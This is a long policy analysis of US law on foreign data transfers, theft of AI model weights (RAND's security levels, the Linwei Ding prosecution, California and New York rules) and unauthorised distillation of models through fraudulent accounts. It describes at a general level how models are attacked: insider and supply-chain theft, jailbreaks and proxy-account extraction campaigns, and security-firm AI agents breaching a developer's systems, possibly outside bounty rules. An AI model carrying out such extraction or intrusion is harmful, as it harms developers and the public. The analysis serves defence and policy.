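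*Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA), Congress Must Fix These*, an article on the website Just Security, argues that the act has five drafting flaws that Congress should correct before anyone enforces it. One is the lack of a knowledge requirement. A broker could break the act by selling data to a French company without realising that a Chinese investor held a fifth of the company, whereas the Justice Department's rule generally protects a seller who made reasonable checks and was deceived.

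### Enforcement so far

Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025) reports that, until 8 July 2025, the Justice Department held back from civil cases against companies trying in good faith to comply. The duties on audits and some reports took effect in October, and White & Case (2026) confirm that every part of the rule has applied since then. As of August 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under the rule.

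The FTC had not publicly brought a case under PADFAA by mid-2025, although Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called the act a priority, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement to Help Limit Exposure*. On 9 February 2026, the commission sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, which it did not name. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reports that these companies were offering products that revealed whether people were in the armed forces. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the law. Private lawyers have also started to test claims based on the federal rules about foreign data transfers, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026).

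### Objections and the government's replies

Businesses objected to the cost. The Department of Justice estimated it at about $459 million a year across about 4,500 companies, and called this very low because it equals 0.3 per cent of the revenue of the computing and data-hosting industry. That comparison does not show the effect on small companies, which make up about 90 per cent of those affected and would each pay around $32,000 a year. A broker with revenue of $500,000 would pay more than 6 per cent of it. The department accepts that many small firms may suffer significantly. It expects the security benefits to far outweigh the costs, but it could not quantify those benefits.

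One commenter said the rule discriminated against China and broke world trade rules. The department replied that it chose the six countries for their conduct, and that the agreement on trade in services has a security exception. Researchers feared losing foreign partners. The department pointed to the exemptions for federally funded work and many medical trials, and noted that the rule usually doesn't cover scientists who exchange data without payment. But it refused a general exemption for privately funded research, because that research isn't subject to the federal conditions that protect data in the exempt projects. A university may therefore need a licence to pay a Chinese laboratory to sequence 150 Americans' genomes if a private foundation funds the work, but may not need one if a federal grant does.

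Some commenters wanted the rule to borrow from privacy law. The department answered that the rule is meant to protect the country rather than individuals, so it leaves sales between Americans almost untouched. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it makes the rule easier to evade. A Chinese intelligence service could set up a Delaware company to buy the data, and an American seller would not have to include the clause against resale, which is compulsory only for foreign buyers. This would be illegal evasion, but someone would have to discover it. Limiting the collection and sale of location data within the United States would leave less for such a company to buy.

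The rule also does nothing to stop hacking. While the department was finishing it, the FBI and CISA announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and stolen customers' call records. The department replies that theft needs other remedies, and that closing the legal market is still worthwhile because buying data is cheap and reliable. This is a fair defence, but the rule leaves most databases no safer than before, because CISA's requirements apply only to companies that make restricted deals. A hospital that has no dealings with China can comply fully with the rule and still have its patients' records stolen by a Chinese hacker.

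## What protects model weights from theft?

Anyone who can read the file containing a frontier model's weights can copy it. A thief would then have the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing, without paying for it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model like GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words at the time. To run a stolen model, the thief would need only suitable computers and the model's design, which the weights themselves may reveal.

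The developer also cannot control how a stolen copy is used. It can monitor its customers and close the account of one who asks for help with a cyberattack, but it cannot see what a thief does with the copy, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The size of a frontier model's weights helps protect them from theft. They can take up terabytes, so copying them over a network is slow and fairly easy to notice. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days. A model's design is much harder to guard, because an engineer can memorise it.

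### How a thief could get them

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack. Many are also used against other computer systems. An outsider might exploit outdated software, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Some of the tools are cheap, and anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it plugs into.

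A thief can also go through a supplier, such as a contractor with access to the developer's systems or a software library that the developer builds into its own code. Or the thief can use an insider, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or by getting an accomplice hired. (Two of the 38 methods copy a model through its answers, which raises separate legal questions.)

The experts largely agreed on what ordinary criminals can do and that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed much more about what the strongest states can do. Many of the national security specialists said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public incidents would understate the danger.

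Developers have started to take insider risk seriously. Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications.

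### RAND's five levels

RAND's most influential contribution was a scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the kind of attack a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
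| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels give officials and companies a common vocabulary. Without one, a developer can claim "strong security" and nobody can tell whether it means protection against amateur hackers or against the Chinese Ministry of State Security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, builds on the scale by setting out detailed requirements for data centres at the top level. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same approach to the methods and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

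The leading developers seem to be in the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

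The objection is fair because outsiders cannot see many of the measures that decide a company's level. But it matters less because Anthropic itself had conceded the main point. In a risk report in August, it said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard.

### What the law requires prosecutors to prove

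US law on stolen weights mostly applies after the theft. The main statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as spying. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes hacking, whatever the hacker takes.

| Law | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Maximum consequence for a person |
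|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 (theft of trade secrets) | Prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took or received a trade secret, meaning to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years in prison |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 (economic espionage) | Prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent it controls | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
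| Defend Trade Secrets Act | The owner | The defendant obtained the secret by means they knew or should have known were improper, or wrongly used or disclosed it | Damages, up to tripled for wilful and malicious theft; court orders |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, main offence of obtaining information | Prosecutors; sometimes the victim | The defendant intentionally entered a computer, or part of one, without authorisation and obtained information | Usually 5 years for a first offence committed for profit |

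Both trade secret laws protect information only if secrecy gives it economic value and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The unpublished weights of a commercial model almost certainly meet the first condition. A developer that let dozens of researchers keep copies on their laptops might have trouble meeting the second. The law therefore gives companies a reason to protect their weights, but the standard is modest, and a company could meet it without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

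Suppose an engineer copies her employer's weights to a private drive and takes them to a start-up in Shanghai. Prosecutors would have a good case under section 1832, because she knows that a rival's use of the model will hurt her employer. Section 1831 would require evidence connecting the theft to the Chinese government, and the start-up is private. The hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, might not apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a number-plate database for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The engineer could make the same argument if her job allowed her to open the weights.

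A hacker in Shanghai who broke in from outside would clearly violate the act, and section 1831 would also apply if he worked for the state. But he would be hard to catch. American prosecutors have charged many Chinese state hackers who have never appeared in an American court.

A civil suit has a lower standard of proof than a criminal prosecution and can move faster. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the seizure of a stolen file before the defendant knows about the suit. A seizure could help in the first hours after an employee leaves with a drive. It would not help once someone had posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, because a court cannot make a published file secret again.

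### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution over stolen AI technology shows why the difference between the two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act matters. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This technology is used to train large models, but the files did not include a model's weights.

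While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese company, Rongshu, that offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that federal prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

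Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that section 1831 does not require foreign sponsorship, despite the word "espionage" in its title, according to Courthouse News. It was enough if Ding intended or knew that China's government would benefit. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*).

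In August, Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to documents about copying Google's computing platform to meet China's needs, and to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme. The evidence connected him to Chinese technology companies rather than to the state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. At an earlier hearing after the trial, Chhabria had called it a "real stretch" to find the espionage charges proved beyond reasonable doubt, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

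For the seven thefts, Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

Prosecutors have struggled to prove the foreign government element before, even against a state-owned company. Another judge in the same federal district acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese state, of economic espionage, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. Section 1831 is still usable after these two cases, since intercepted messages or payments from a ministry could prove intent. But a thief who takes weights to a Chinese company will often leave the kind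 of evidence that Ding left. The likely charge is then ordinary theft, and the maximum of ten years per count is a poor guide to the actual sentence.

### What California and New York require beforehand

Two states have laws that address the security of model weights before anyone steals them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026.

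| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who counts as a large developer | A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |
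| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased" weights against anyone, "internal or external", who might alter or transfer them without permission. The framework therefore has to address risks from the developer's own staff. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers can use only online.

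Neither law sets a level of security. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A company that promised level 4 security and delivered level 2 could face a penalty, but one that disclosed level 2 security and maintained it might not. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The requirement also gives outsiders something to check, though developers can leave out details that would help an attacker.

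The thresholds also leave gaps because they are based on computing and revenue. A small company that trained a very capable model efficiently would have no duty to describe how it protects the weights. The fines are small for the companies the laws do cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

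Under California's reporting duty, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025). If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not have to be reported. A report made after someone had used the model to hurt people would come too late to help the authorities prevent that harm.

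New York may go further, because its amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already enforces detailed cybersecurity duties for banks and insurers under Part 500, so it has more experience judging companies' defences than most AI regulators. The federal government may try to stop the department, since the administration opposes separate state rules for AI.

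### Is there a federal duty?

No federal rule requires AI developers in general to secure their weights. The framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act will cover weights only in defence systems, and it does not bind contractors yet. Export controls may restrict where a company sends certain weights, but that is separate from how well the company protects them domestically.

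U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI and the points in the supply chain or development process where access would most help an adversary. It must also suggest ways to detect and recover from attacks. The section sets no deadline, and companies don't have to follow the guidance. The NSA may classify it, so some developers may never see all of it.

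Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more on security and that the government should require it. The case for requiring more is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It loses an advantage over competitors, but the public bears the risk that criminals or a hostile army will use the model. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

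One argument against requiring strict security is that isolation slows researchers down. A duty to reach level 5 may also be impossible to meet for now. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and a private company is unlikely to do better alone. A duty to reach level 3 is more realistic because the leading developers are already close to it, and it would at least bind a competitor that had decided to save money on security. Developers would need the government's help, as well as regulation, to protect weights from foreign governments.

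### Help for willing companies

Section 4(c) of the national security memorandum NSPM-11 offers such help. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that build the most advanced AI.

The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, so that a developer learns which groups are targeting it and how. Government and company teams may jointly attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Agencies may help vet staff, which could catch an applicant with a false identity whom an ordinary background check would miss. They may also help protect data centres and do security research that no company could do alone. They may offer technical support similar to the free services the NSA provides to defence contractors, such as blocking connections to malicious websites.

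The memorandum does not require the agencies to name the companies, publish any agreement or report on the results, so outsiders may be unable to tell how much the agencies have set up, even though the deadline has passed. The Next Web reports that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

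Companies have good reasons to accept the partnerships. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes them as an incentive that accompanies lucrative government contracts. But the developer with the weakest security may be the least willing to show it to the NSA, and section 4(c) of the memorandum gives the agencies no power to insist. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a company in a dispute with the Defense Department may hesitate to open its systems to that department.

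### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Secretly recording other people's private conversations can violate federal wiretap law and California's eavesdropping law, whatever the topic. Trade secret law could also apply if the executives discussed unpublished research, but prosecutors would have to show that the engineer meant to take trade secrets for someone else's benefit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply only if the engineer also accessed a computer without permission. Much of what an eavesdropper could learn in such a room is the know-how that RAND's July report addressed. SB 53's security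 provision mentions only weights, so a developer could comply with it without protecting its meeting rooms.

In the second incident, AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, 2026).

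Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main question is whether Anthropic had authorised the access. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find flaws and permits them to look within certain rules. Anthropic said that Cathedral broke those rules, and Cathedral said that it followed the standards of security research. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral may have lacked authorisation for at least part of what it did, and Anthropic could sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating. A criminal case is less likely, because the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the act. However, a researcher who goes further than a test requires may lose that protection.

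Trade secret law is a poor fit unless Cathedral took secrets to profit from them or pass them on. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the intrusion as a theft of weights, even if Cathedral's agents had copied the weights, as long as nobody died or was injured as a result.

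## Is it theft to copy a model through its answers?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy much of a rival model's ability without access to its weights. It is routine and lawful when the copied model's owner allows it. US officials and politicians often call unauthorised distillation theft, but the laws against theft fit it badly, and the government has so far responded mostly with warnings.

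### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model that can fix programming errors. The developer sends 100,000 faulty programs to a large model, stores the corrections and trains the small model to produce the same corrections when given the same programs. The student's weights are quite different from the teacher's, but it behaves like the teacher on that kind of task. It learns much less about subjects the developer never asked about.

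*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four ways a teacher model can help train a student model. The teacher can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from data the student's developer already has, or grade the student's attempts at hard problems. A developer that uses the teacher only for grading may collect just scores, and it would be hard to argue that anyone owns those.

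Developers often distil their own large models into versions that cost less to run. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. But the large American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

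### The false accounts

The government objects to large-scale collection by companies that get around these restrictions. These companies buy access from intermediaries called "transfer stations", which can hide who is using the model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to make the traffic look normal. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

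Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In a report of 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Asia Times reported. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so an individual account need not look suspicious. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

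OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning about "new, obfuscated methods". Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not name a culprit.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

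China denies wrongdoing. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American claims groundless. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry's complaint of a double standard has some merit, because American developers trained their models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. But defending distillation in general does not address the allegation about false accounts.

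Outsiders can do little to check developers' claims that rivals copied their models, because the best evidence is in account records, payment details and network addresses that the developers hold. The developers also have a commercial interest in presenting cheaper rivals as cheats. DeepSeek's papers describe distillation, but that does not prove that the answers it used came from an American model.

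Some of the dates in the September advisory conflict with public release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download under a permissive licence. Several developers reported the campaigns separately, and these oddities don't disprove them, but the government should produce better evidence before it punishes a named company.

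### How much ability carries over

Early research suggested that a copy picks up the original model's style more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

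Distillation works better for step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a much smaller open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with DeepSeek's R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When trained by trial and error instead, it solved only 47 per cent. However, DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, and American developers often hide their models' reasoning, so someone distilling one of those models covertly might get worse results.

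The research group Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent training set for R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimates that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 23 to 63 times as many, which is easily enough to make a difference. But MiniMax made most of the exchanges, and nobody outside the three companies knows how much of the material they used or how good it was.

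To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It reports that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that one unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that person is right, Z.AI was counting on American models' answers for at least part of its training.

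### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also warned that these campaigns let distillers remove security measures and mechanisms meant to keep a model neutral and truthful. He named no companies and accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including building open models.

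Kratsios conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The developer therefore loses less than it would if someone stole the weights, which would give the thief the original model's full performance. It may still lose customers who need only what the cheaper model does well.

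The memorandum commits the administration to four things, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises:

- telling US AI companies which foreign actors are attempting distillation and how
- helping companies coordinate their defences
- developing best practices with industry for detecting and countering the campaigns
- exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable

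The first three help the companies, as do the partnerships that NSPM-11 offers for protecting weights. Only the fourth could penalise a distiller, and it commits the government to exploring measures but not to adopting any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises NSTM-4 for naming no specific penalties and for ignoring the connection with advanced chips.

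In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with other companies and cloud providers, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The last recommendation could hurt honest customers. A bank that sends a model thousands of nearly identical requests to classify documents may look like a distiller, and it would not know that its answers had become worse.

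### Which laws apply?

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou buys access to Claude through 5,000 accounts under false names, has it solve a million programming problems, and trains its own model on the solutions. Several laws could apply, even though the laboratory has not taken a file or prevented Anthropic from using anything.

Anthropic's most straightforward claim is for breach of contract, because its terms forbid both the use and the false details. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, and that may be just the reseller. Anthropic would also have to prove its losses from the breach, and then collect from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

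Copyright offers developers less protection. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to have copyright in the United States, so an answer written entirely by Claude probably has none. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or facts, which are most of what the student model learns. A copyright suit would also be awkward for American developers, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use.

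Trade secret law is more promising but uncertain. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, so it can hardly call an individual answer secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. But the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and the laboratory lied about who it was.

The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a program collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even if each quote was public. Anthropic could argue that a million solutions similarly reveal what makes Claude valuable, although a model is much harder to reconstruct from its answers than a database is from its quotes. Its case would be stronger if the laboratory had used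 deception to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. According to Just Security, whether systematically extracted answers qualify as trade secrets at all is a "novel question."

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not require the information taken to be secret. Just Security suggests that the Act may apply more directly, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Breaking a website's terms is usually not enough to violate it, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute people merely for opening accounts under false names where a site forbids it. The case is stronger if the developer has told a particular company to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. A laboratory that came back under false names after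 a ban would be in a similar position, although American prosecutors would struggle to arrest anyone in Hangzhou.

The government has stronger tools in national security law, which don't depend on who owns a model's answers. One is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that can't receive American goods and technology without a licence. To list an organisation, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The use of the false accounts would probably meet that standard.

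But listing a company may not stop it from distilling. BIS listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The September advisory accuses it of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips, but a company that already uses false names to reach a chatbot can keep doing so.

The government has also held back for diplomatic reasons. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, that the White House had decided not to put DeepSeek on the list because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. By mid-October, the government had not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

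Sanctions could do more damage. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, and can do the same to the resellers and individual engineers involved. An existing order on cyberattacks might already cover distillation, but Just Security recommends a new one with milder first steps, such as barring American cloud companies from supplying computing power for training. Full sanctions might lead China to restrict rare earth exports, and would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on the sanctioned laboratories' open models. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act also authorises sanctions for significant trade secret theft, but it is unsettled whether copying a model through its answers counts as such theft.

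### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The bill would create a process for using these tools. Despite its title, it does not make distillation a form of trade secret theft, and IAPS wants Congress to add a clause that does.

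The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify which organisations in countries of concern had carried out "model extraction attacks", and which businesses had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would publish the names and update its assessment every year for three years. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add those named to the Entity List. The president could also impose full sanctions but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops.

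The assessments may be more useful than the penalties, since existing law already allows the penalties. So far, most of the detailed public evidence has come from the companies that say they are victims. The department would have to document each attacker's methods and the role of distillation in its models, and a report to Congress would give outsiders more evidence to examine.

The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters may try to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. A separate bipartisan proposal would have NIST help companies counter distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

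### Would chip controls do more?

A laboratory needs a lot of computing power to train a model on the answers it collects. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has told Congress that China's shortage of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. On this view, the government would do better to enforce its chip export rules than to track down fake accounts.

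The usual reply is that distillation weakens the chip controls. The teacher runs on American computers, so the student's developer gets high-quality training data without using its own scarce chips to produce it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) makes the same point about the spread of distillation in China.

Recent reporting gives some support to both sides. Z.AI's delay came partly from safeguards against distillation, while Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas, according to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times. Chip controls seem to be the stronger measure, at least against Moonshot, but the safeguards still have a purpose, since a company short of chips has more reason to get its training data from someone else's model.

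### Does antitrust law stop companies from cooperating?

A distiller can spread its questions across OpenAI, Anthropic and several cloud services, so that each sees only part of the campaign. The companies could defend themselves by sharing what they see, but they are competitors, and their lawyers worry that regulators could treat sharing information about customers as collusion. Bloomberg reported in April that this uncertainty was limiting what companies shared through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

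Just Security argues that narrow exchanges of information, such as the signs of a fraudulent network, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that cautious lawyers will still keep companies from sharing until the government confirms this. The government gave a similar assurance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

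A statement would help, but privacy promises are a separate obstacle. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their questions and answers with the companies that made the models. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see a campaign to copy Claude through Amazon's service, whatever antitrust law allows. Amazon could look for suspicious patterns itself, but it has less to lose from distillation than Anthropic does.

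### Could open research suffer?

Researchers use distillation to build small models that a university can afford to run, and safety researchers send models large numbers of unusual questions to find their weaknesses. Either activity can look like an attack. Experts quoted in a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A company can rewrite these private contracts at any time, so it could partly decide what counts as an attack under federal law. The experts also worry that the government could add an organisation to the public list on an AI company's word, without independent evidence.

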